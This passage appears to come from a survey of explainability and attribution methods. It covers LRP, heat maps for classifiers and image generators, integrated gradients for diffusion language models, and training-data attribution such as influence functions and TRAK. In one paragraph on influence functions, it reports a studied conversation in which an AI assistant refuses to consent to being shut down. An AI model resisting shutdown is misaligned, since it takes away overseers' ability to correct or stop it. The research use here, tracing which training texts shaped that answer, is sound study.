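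According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the whole network. A function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged, and a product of two matrices gives half to each factor. For the softmax, with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R'_i$, the rule is

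$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_jR'_j\Big)$$

This rule does not strictly conserve relevance among the inputs. When all $N$ inputs are zero, the softmax still returns $1/N$ for each, but the rule assigns the inputs no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a hidden bias term, and report that earlier rules that forced the inputs to absorb all the relevance were often numerically unstable. Unlike Shapley values, an AttnLRP map therefore need not add up to the score it explains.

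AttnLRP needs a separate rule for every kind of operation, so it may not run on a model with a new type of attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes running LRP on the graph of operations that deep learning software records during a forward pass, which would make it independent of the architecture. Even when LRP runs correctly, its rules can still divide relevance badly. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how LRP scores can also differ from the effect of removing one input at a time.

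### Weak transfer among image classifiers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained image classifiers. These are the convolutional network ResNet-50, the original style of vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer transformers that change how attention works. For example, Swin-B computes attention within small windows, and the two EfficientViT models replace the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. Each method explains the predicted class on the same 1,000 photographs, for which ImageNet-S supplies exact outlines of the objects.

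The benchmark measures localisation in two ways. The pointing score is the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the smallest rectangle around the object. These rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61. The energy score is the share of the map's total weight that falls inside the object's exact outline, and a random map scores 0.18. Each table cell gives the pointing score first and the energy score second.

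| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
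| Integrated gradients | 0.92 / – | 0.64 / – | 0.66 / – | 0.90 / – |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. Grad-CAM++ replaces the average gradient in Grad-CAM with a more complicated weighting.

Grad-CAM has one of the best pointing scores on ResNet-50 but scores worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each classifier and found an average correlation between rankings of 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a method that did well on ResNet-50 to do well on a newer model.

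The energy scores give different results from the pointing scores, which are easy to satisfy. The pointing score checks one pixel against a large and usually central rectangle, so a perfect 1.00 means only that the peak was always inside the rectangle. Grad-CAM's map for Swin-B has a perfect pointing score but puts only about half of its weight on the object, partly because the map starts as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and cannot follow an outline. No method has an energy score above 0.60 on any classifier. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight, which means much of Grad-CAM's lead came from the choice of metric. Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT-B2, with an energy score of 0.27.

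Nishankar and colleagues attribute that failure to linear attention, which they think spreads information evenly over the grid. In 20 images, EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across space as Swin's. Such spreading cannot be the full explanation, since ViT-B/16 also lets every patch draw on every other and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there. VarGrad's good result on EfficientViT-B2 still suggests that the classifier responds to the object and that Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place.

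They explain Grad-CAM++ in more detail. Its weights are ratios of higher-order derivatives, and the denominator can come close to zero when attention links all patches at once. Small changes to the image should then produce very different maps. This happened on ViT-B/16, where the benchmark's instability score for Grad-CAM++ was 17.18, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. A few images account for much of the ViT-B/16 average. In a second run on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image reached 523.

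Attention rollout and AttnLRP could run only on ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 has no attention, and the newer transformers have no class token and use forms of attention for which AttnLRP has no published rules. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP had a pointing score of 0.83, while rollout scored 0.64, barely above the score of a random point. Rollout's maps were the most stable in the benchmark, but they were nearly flat and so had little room to change.

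The benchmark is less informative about faithfulness. Its main faithfulness measure correlates the scores of randomly chosen groups of pixels with the drop in the class score when those pixels are altered. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly ($p=0.57$). Localisation is closer to a measure of plausibility. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, and both localisation scores would count that as an error.

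The researchers also used only one random seed. Their classifiers range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size. For example, Grad-CAM's pointing score was 0.70 on the smaller EfficientViT and 0.55 on the larger one, and size may account for some of that gap. The results also depend on implementation. Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one combination of software and layer and 0.27 with another. The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every score, so pixels that AttnLRP marks as evidence against a class count as evidence for it. These problems affect the exact numbers more than the overall finding that transfer is weak even between classifiers.

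### From a class score to generated text

AttnLRP can start from a language model's next-token logit just as it starts from a class logit. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on vision transformers and on three language models that are now several generations old (LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5). They report that it was more faithful than the alternatives, including perturbation methods, and that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave noisy results on large transformers.

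Mixtral, like OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. The router's jumps break the completeness guarantee of integrated gradients, but they cannot affect AttnLRP, because it uses only the activations from the actual run. For the same reason, AttnLRP's scores contain no information about what the router would do if a word were missing.

LRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network, so some of its results can be checked directly by changing those neurons. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the model's next word was "Arctic". The researchers used AttnLRP to find a relevant neuron that responds to words such as "freezing" and "winter". When they disabled it and activated other neurons, they could change the continuation to "Desert" or "Candy Store". This is better evidence than a convincing heat map because it shows that the neurons AttnLRP picked out affect the output. However,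 it is only one chosen example.

AttnLRP can explain a longer text with little extra computation. Each of its rules is linear in the relevance it receives, so an analyst can start from the logits of all 40 tokens in a fixed summary at once and get the sum of 40 separate explanations in one backward pass. Opposite effects can cancel in that sum, as they can with Shapley values. The result also explains logits rather than log probabilities, a choice that changed the rankings in Nguyen's experiment.

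The model's own earlier words are a problem here too, and they can even distort heat maps over pictures. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, studied models that describe images in words. A common way to explain a generated word is to take the internal state at each image patch and compute the logit that the model's output layer would assign to that word. Liang and colleagues found that the resulting map often shares patterns with the maps of preceding words, even of punctuation. Their correction has two steps:

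- They resize or shift the image so that the patch boundaries fall in different places, compute a map for each version and average the maps.
- They combine the maps of the preceding words into one context map, fit it to the map of the current word and subtract the fitted part.

On Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, the corrected maps agreed with the objects' regions better than an earlier method's maps did, scoring 44.5 against 39.1 on one set of captioned images and 37.2 against 30.8 on another. The subtraction may also remove real evidence. If a caption mentions a dog and then its leash, both words may depend on the same part of the image, and the subtraction removes whatever the two maps share. The mathematical argument for its stability assumes that the true evidence does not overlap the context map.

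### Integrated gradients for diffusion language models

Because diffusion language models fill in a text over many rounds, an explanation can cover when the prompt mattered as well as which words did. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapted integrated gradients to this setting. At each step $t$, they explain how strongly the model supports the words it has filled in so far:

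$$F_t=\sum_{i}m_i\log p_t(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the output, and $m_i$ is 1 if the model has already filled that position and 0 otherwise. For two of their three tasks they use an adjusted version that does not grow with the number of filled positions. They then apply integrated gradients to the activations of one layer of the network:

$$\text{DLIG}_t=(a-a')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

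The vector $a$ contains the layer's activations with the prompt present, and $a'$ contains those with the prompt masked and the generated words unchanged. The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication of the two vectors. Repeating this for many layers and steps gives a grid of scores.

The guarantees of integrated gradients apply to $F_t$ because it is differentiable almost everywhere with respect to the activations. The scores at one layer and step therefore add up to the difference in $F_t$ between the original and masked prompts. Because each denoising step has its own target, the scores do not measure how much each step contributed to the final text. Aswal and Hudelot checked the sum at 72 combinations of layer and step, using 1,000 points along the integration path, and found an error of at most 0.8%. However, they checked only one short run, and their main analyses used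 12 points.

They tried the method on DiffuGPT-M (355 million parameters) to test three guesses about the model's behaviour. The first task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered "yes" too often, with 91% accuracy when the meanings matched and 36% when they differed. The attributions for both answers centred just above layer 7 of 24, which counts against the guess that "yes" and "no" rely on different depths of the network. Unlike "no" answers, "yes" answers were already confident at the first step.

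In the second task, the model had to follow a chain of facts, such as "Bob is a yerpus; every yerpus is a zumpus", mixed with irrelevant ones. When it chose the wrong option, its attributions still fell on the correct chain about as often as when it was right. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the errors come from how the model uses the facts. Their conclusion does not cover the 145 of 500 test answers they excluded, in which the model named the wrong subject or an option that the question had not offered. In the third task, the model filled in the missing middle sentence of a story. It drew on the text on both sides of the gap, but more on the text before it. Greater reliance on this context was associated with better sentences only in the later steps.

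As Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge, these findings are hypotheses, because none of the experiments changed the model's internals to see whether its answers changed. The total effect of masking the prompt is real, but how much of it each position receives depends on the chosen path. At deeper layers, attention has already mixed information from the prompt's words, so the score at the position of "Bob" may reflect information from the rest of the sentence. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies, since the method is linear and complete.

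### Word maps for generated images

A classifier's heat map scores each pixel of the input image by its effect on one label. Heat maps for image generators look similar, but the input is a prompt, so they score each pixel of the output image by how much one word of the prompt influenced it.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known early method in *What the DAAM*. They decided against gradients, which would need a backward pass for every pixel and every denoising step. They also rejected perturbation, because even small changes to the input gave a very different image, which left no stable picture in which to measure the effect. They instead used the attention weights that Stable Diffusion 2.0 already computes. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation in stages and then enlarges it again. Cross-attention layers in this network bring in the prompt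 and assign every word a weight between 0 and 1 at each location in the image.

DAAM collects these weights in four steps:

1. Record the weight of word $k$ at every location, for each attention head $h$, each layer $i$ and each denoising step $t$.
2. Enlarge all of these grids to the size of the final image, since the deeper layers work at lower resolution.
3. Add them up: $D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t,i,h}\tilde F^{(i)}_{t,k,h}(x,y)$, where $\tilde F$ is an enlarged grid.
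4. If a sharp outline is needed, keep the pixels that reach a fixed fraction of the maximum, such as 0.4.

To evaluate the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with swapped nouns, and outlined each noun's object by hand. They measured intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by their combined area. At a threshold of 0.4, DAAM scored 60.7 (out of 100) on the ordinary captions. Marking the whole image scored 21.1. The better of two segmentation models trained without labels scored 53.6, and CLIPSeg, which was trained on labelled outlines, scored 71.6. DAAM had an advantage over the models trained without labels because it was given the nouns. It scored 58.3 on the swapped captions, so it also worked for unusual scenes.

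Many words do not refer to anything with an outline. For these words, the researchers measured plausibility by asking people to rate how well a map reflected its word. They excluded words that raters found too abstract, such as "the". Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair".

The maps also helped diagnose errors. Prompts that name two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", often produced only one of them, and the maps of the two words overlapped more in such cases. Maps for adjectives spread far beyond the object being described. When Tang and colleagues kept the layout of the scene fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed.

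Later papers avoid summing all the attention maps together. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) estimates which attention heads respond most to a given visual concept and uses those instead of averaging over all heads. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate, so a user can see how two words compete for the same area. A single DAAM map would hide the effect of a word that mattered only in the early steps.

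Diffusion transformers have replaced U-Nets in many leading image generators. Some, such as Flux, process text and image tokens together and update both in every layer. An analyst can still extract the attention between a prompt word and the image, but only for words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding separate tokens for concepts such as "sky" or "dragon". These concept tokens use the same learned matrices as the prompt and receive information from the image and from each other. The picture does not change, because the image and prompt tokens receive no information from the concept tokens.

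For the heat map, Helbling and colleagues compare the output vectors of the attention layer rather than its weights:

$$\phi=\text{softmax}\big(o_x\,o_c^{\top}\big)$$

where $o_x$ are the outputs at the image patches and $o_c$ those of the concept tokens. They average the result over the last 10 of 18 layers. The next table gives intersection over union on two sets of photographs, one with a single main object per image and one that includes images with several.

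| Method | Generator | Single object | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL (U-Net) | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights | Flux (transformer) | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux (transformer) | 71.0 | 51.4 |

The improvement is large, above all for images with several objects. But the test used real photographs, to which the researchers added noise before passing them through Flux. It shows that the network's representations separate objects well, but a good segmentation score is weak evidence that a map explains how Flux generates a new image. On the single-object photographs, the attention maps of DINO, a vision model that does not generate images, scored 69.4, almost as high as ConceptAttention. The concept tokens also cannot have affected the picture, because the image tokens do not attend to them. A map for "dragon" therefore shows where the model's representation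 resembles a dragon, but not why the model generated one there.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

Rollout and DAAM both treat a high attention weight as a sign of influence. Researchers have disputed this since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. The attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights fit one prediction, no single set can be the reason for it.

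Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one input does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. They instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, which proved harder than swapping weights one input at a time. They also transferred attention weights to a simpler classifier, and the original weights helped it more than the alternative ones did. They argue that an explanation need not be unique, and that whether attention counts as one depends on what the user wants from it. Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper to support the claim that attention alone does not adequately explain a model. They add that attention maps ignore the feed-forward blocks, where language models appear to store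 much of their factual knowledge.

Part of the criticism is weaker for image generators. Rollout gives the same map for every label, but cross-attention gives a separate map for each word. There is also direct evidence that the attention weights affect the image. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that controls the cross-attention maps to preserve a picture's layout when the prompt's wording changes. Attention therefore helps determine where things go in the picture, whereas in Jain and Wallace's experiments very different attention could leave the prediction almost unchanged.

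The sum of the weights can still misstate each word's influence. A layer multiplies every weight by a value vector, so a word with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. DAAM would rank the first word higher. The text encoder also mixes information between words before they reach the image, so the embedding of "teapot" in "a blue teapot" may already carry some of the blue. A map that fits an object's outline might also depend little on what the cross-attention layers have learned. A randomisation test could check this by replacing those layers' learned weights with random ones.

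To test whether a word's heat map shows where the word influenced the picture, a researcher could fix the starting noise and the layout, replace the word, and measure how many of the changed pixels lie inside its map. Tang and colleagues' experiment with adjectives suggests this design. Deleting the word and generating the picture again is a worse test because the new picture may have a different layout, as they found in their pilot experiments.

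## Tracing outputs to training data

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on an output. A heat map can show which part of a picture responded to the word "giraffe", but not which training photographs influenced how the generator depicts giraffes. The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and see what changes; this change is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for a million examples would take a million training runs, so nearly all methods estimate it instead.

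### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an estimate from classical statistics into deep learning. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Suppose one example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy

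$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Because $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, the first term is then roughly $H(\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ and describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in parameters gives $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example, and dividing by $\epsilon$, gives the influence of $z$ on that loss:

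$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal I/n$.

A one-parameter model shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the model predicts a single number $\theta$, with loss $\frac12(z-\theta)^2$. From the training data 1, 2 and 6 it learns the mean, 3. Here $H=1$ and the gradient for the example 6 is $3-6=-3$, so removing that example should change the prediction by $\frac13\times(-3)=-1$, to 2. Retraining without it gives 1.5. The estimated change is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, here two thirds, but the difference hardly matters with thousands of examples.

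A training example can influence a prediction without resembling the input. When Koh and Liang explained how an image classifier had recognised a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. They also used the formula to find the cause of errors in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had been readmitted and one who had not, and the model then misclassified many children. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

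The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, a condition neural networks do not meet. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small convolutional network that had not converged, after adding a damping term to the Hessian to make it invertible. The predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after removing an example they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, which is an easier test for a formula that assumes small changes.

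### From labels to text

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied the formula to text classifiers. The formula carries over to language models because their training loss, the negative log probability of a text, is a classifier's loss summed over the tokens. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note that the algorithms work without modification in both settings. They explain the log probability of a fixed answer given its prompt, as Captum does for input attribution.

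The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it impractical to invert for a large model. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation (EK-FAC) that treats each layer separately and is easy to invert. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the previous record was a vision model with 300 million. Computing a gradient for every training text would still have taken as much computation as pretraining the model, so they searched only part of the data. In some experiments they kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this filter biases the results because it excludes texts that are related to the query in meaning but not in wording. In other experiments they compressed the gradients of many queries so that they could search a larger, unfiltered sample for all of them in one pass.

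One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was also spread over many texts, which suggests that the models' typical answers were not copies of a few sources. More surprisingly, a training text had almost no influence if it contained the query's key phrases in reverse order.

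These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were already well behind the state of the art in 2023. The scores also apply to the pretrained models, but the assistant that gave the answer had been trained further.

### A score for classifiers and generators alike

A convincing list of influential texts is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a measure based on whether the scores can predict what happens when the training data change. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) takes four steps to compute:

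1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a new model on each.
2. Record each new model's output for the example to be explained, such as the log probability of a fixed text.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and actual outputs.

Suppose a method gives four training texts, $a$ to $d$, scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The table shows four subsets of two texts each, with invented results for the retrained models.

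| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Rank | Actual log probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 0.8 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| $a, c$ | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 | 2 |
| $b, d$ | 0.1 | 3 | −2.1 | 4 |
| $c, d$ | −0.1 | 4 | −1.9 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 0, 0, 1 and 1, and for $m$ subsets with rank differences $d_j$ the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.8$$

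This procedure does not depend on the kind of model. The output can be a classifier's logit, a text's log probability or a diffusion model's loss on an image, and researchers have used the LDS for both discriminative and generative models. For a generator, the LDS tests how probable the original output remains after retraining, not what the retrained model would generate instead.

The LDS can show how the examples compare with each other, but not whether an example helped or harmed. Adding 0.3 to all four scores in the example would give $d$ a positive score, but would raise every prediction by 0.6 and leave the LDS at 0.8. *FrED* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it interprets a high correlation as a sign that the scores capture each example's marginal contribution.

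The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of the data, with five models per half because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Five hundred runs are feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

### TRAK and its transfer to diffusion models

TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, was designed for classifiers. It starts from the output function $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. Random projection first shrinks each gradient to a manageable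 length. In simplified form, the scores for an example $z$ are

$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the shrunken gradient for $z$, and $\Phi$ stacks the gradients of all the training examples. The diagonal matrix $Q$ contains $1-p_i$ for each example, so examples the model classifies with confidence get little weight. TRAK averages these results over several models trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

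On image and text classifiers, TRAK's LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, which fit the scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. TRAK needed on average less than a hundredth of the computation. Influence functions had a much lower LDS. The comparison slightly favours TRAK, because Park and colleagues chose its cut-off for small scores to maximise the LDS.

A diffusion model has no $p$ to put into the output function. The exact probability of a finished image would have to take in every noisy path that leads to it, which nobody can compute. Researchers usually substitute the training loss

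$$\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}(x)=\mathbb E_{t,\varepsilon}\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise added to the image and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it. A differently weighted version of this loss gives a bound on the log probability.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, first ran TRAK with gradients of $\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}$. They then tried other functions, including $\mathcal L_{\text{square}}=\mathbb E\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, which measures the size of the estimated noise but not its accuracy. The version with $\mathcal L_{\text{square}}$, called D-TRAK, had a much higher LDS than the original, although there was no theoretical reason to use $\mathcal L_{\text{square}}$. The LDS measured how well the scores predicted $\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}$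 in retrained models, which should have favoured the original. The table gives the LDS for generated images as a percentage, with the number of noise levels at which each method computed gradients. The CIFAR sets contain small photographs of objects and the ArtBench sets contain paintings.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of whole images (CLIP) | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
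| TRAK, 100 levels | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK, 10 levels | 18.8 | 11.1 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| D-TRAK, 100 levels | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |

The bound on the log probability did worst of these options, although it seems the best-justified substitute. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-2 with 1,000 noise levels, it scored 5.8, compared with 15.5 for $\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}$ and 23.9 for $\mathcal L_{\text{square}}$.

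Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that does not use $\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}$. They removed the 1,000 training images that scored highest under each method, retrained the model and generated images again from the same starting noise. The median similarity between the new and original images was 0.88 for D-TRAK and 0.94 for TRAK on CIFAR-2, and 0.77 and 0.84 on ArtBench-2. Removing D-TRAK's top-scoring images changed the outputs more, so its advantage is not an artifact of the LDS.

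The researchers suspect that gradients of $\mathcal L_{\text{square}}$ retain more information about how the model's estimate depends on its parameters, but say that a satisfactory explanation is still missing. TRAK's derivation therefore does not hold for diffusion models, where the method scores higher when researchers ignore the derivation. Even so, the best LDS in the table is 26.5%, a weak correlation. The attribution scores can help a developer find images worth examining, but they are a poor basis for dividing royalties among artists.

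In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), Mlodozeniec and colleagues worked out how to approximate the Hessian for diffusion models. Their method outperformed earlier ones on several measures and appeared able to identify important training images. For uses such as copyright disputes, which require accurate estimates of what retraining would change, they call for better substitutes for an image's probability and better approximations of influence.

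Other methods measure a training image's effect on something other than the loss. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), early influence scores for diffusion models were biased because gradient size depends on the noise level. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) attributed outputs more precisely by comparing a model's predicted distributions instead of its losses. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) computes a training image's effect directly on the model's denoising output, without estimating changes in the weights. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) adds that different training images may matter at different denoising steps, which a single score per image cannot show.

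*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, without using the model, and reports results close to those of gradient-based methods. The method follows from the formula for an ideal denoiser, so it should work to the extent that a real model resembles the ideal one. But if two models trained on the same data generated the same image, the method would give the same explanation for both, even if the models had learned different things.

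### Do influence functions measure influence?

*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* cites a 2020 finding that influence functions are brittle in deep networks, meaning that their results depend on the network's hyperparameters. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the scores poorly match the effect of retraining, but they cite Bae and colleagues, who traced most of the error to two causes. A large network has many equally good minima, so the retrained model is not well defined, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

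Bae and colleagues proposed a different interpretation, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i D\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\hat\theta,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

where $h$ is the network's output and $D$ measures how far that output has moved from its current value. In words, the trained model is adjusted to fit $z$ slightly better while its outputs on the training data and its parameters stay close to what they were. The influence function approximates this adjustment well, and Grosse and colleagues validated their method against it. They did not test how closely the adjustment resembles real training, and expect it to miss abrupt changes such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network. The defence makes the formula accurate by changing what it is supposed to measure. A novelist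 who wants to know whether a model would have written the same passage without her books is still asking about retraining.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing. Better approximations could reduce the first problem, and Bae and colleagues address the second.

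The third objection is harder to assess. An influence score counts only the parameter changes that affect the chosen target. The objection is therefore strongest when that target, such as the log probability of one particular refusal, is a poor stand-in for the behaviour of interest, such as refusing dangerous requests in general. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the weights as a target, so a better stand-in may exist, but this is not guaranteed.

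Redundant training examples cause the same problem as redundant sentences in a prompt. If a hundred articles state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, removing one changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists such redundancy and distracting material among the reasons attribution performs worse. To address this, it scores the tokens of a document separately and combines the highest scores, whereas earlier methods took the gradient of the average loss over the whole document.

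### Causes and matching text

Few researchers have the compute to retrain a language model hundreds of times, so they look for tests that need less. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the tail-patch score, which measures how much extra training on the top-ranked texts raises the probability of the model's original output. To check that this score was meaningful, the researchers then retrained the model without those texts. The two tests can still give different results. For example, a little more training on one of the hundred articles about Canberra may raise the probability of the right answer, while removing that article has no visible effect.

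*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes another option, which is to judge attributions by how useful they are in tasks such as detecting hallucinations, tracing facts and choosing training data. DATE-LM, a benchmark released in 2025, takes this approach to test methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples and tracing facts. In its developers' tests, no method was best at all three. A method can be useful in these tasks without identifying causal influence. For example, a search engine can do well at fact tracing by finding a document that states the fact, even if the model learned it from a different document.

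High influence scores can mislead in a related way. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations on pretraining data for not checking whether the top-ranked texts have the property that matters. If a model correctly states where Marie Curie was born, a high-scoring text might contain that fact, or it might only be another biography with the same sentence structure. That biography may have raised the probability of the answer, but it did not teach the model the fact. One remedy is to compare the scores for several queries that express the same fact in different words.

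OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo language models and finds long passages in it that appear word for word in the public training data. The search takes seconds, and anyone can check the result by comparing the two texts. But OLMoTrace does not estimate influence. A match does not show that the document caused the answer, since the model might have produced a common phrase without it. Text matching also misses influence that leaves no shared wording. For example, it would not have connected the shutdown conversation with the text about the man in the desert, even if that text did influence the answer.

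Both approaches require access that outsiders rarely have. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that leading developers keep the origins of their training data secret. Publishing a model's weights is not enough, because without the data there is nothing to score or search. Even with full access, different families of methods may point to different sources. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a copyright dispute, a verbatim match is enough to show that the model reproduced text from its training data. If the claim is that the model learned an author's style, the parties would have to agree on an attribution method before seeing its results.

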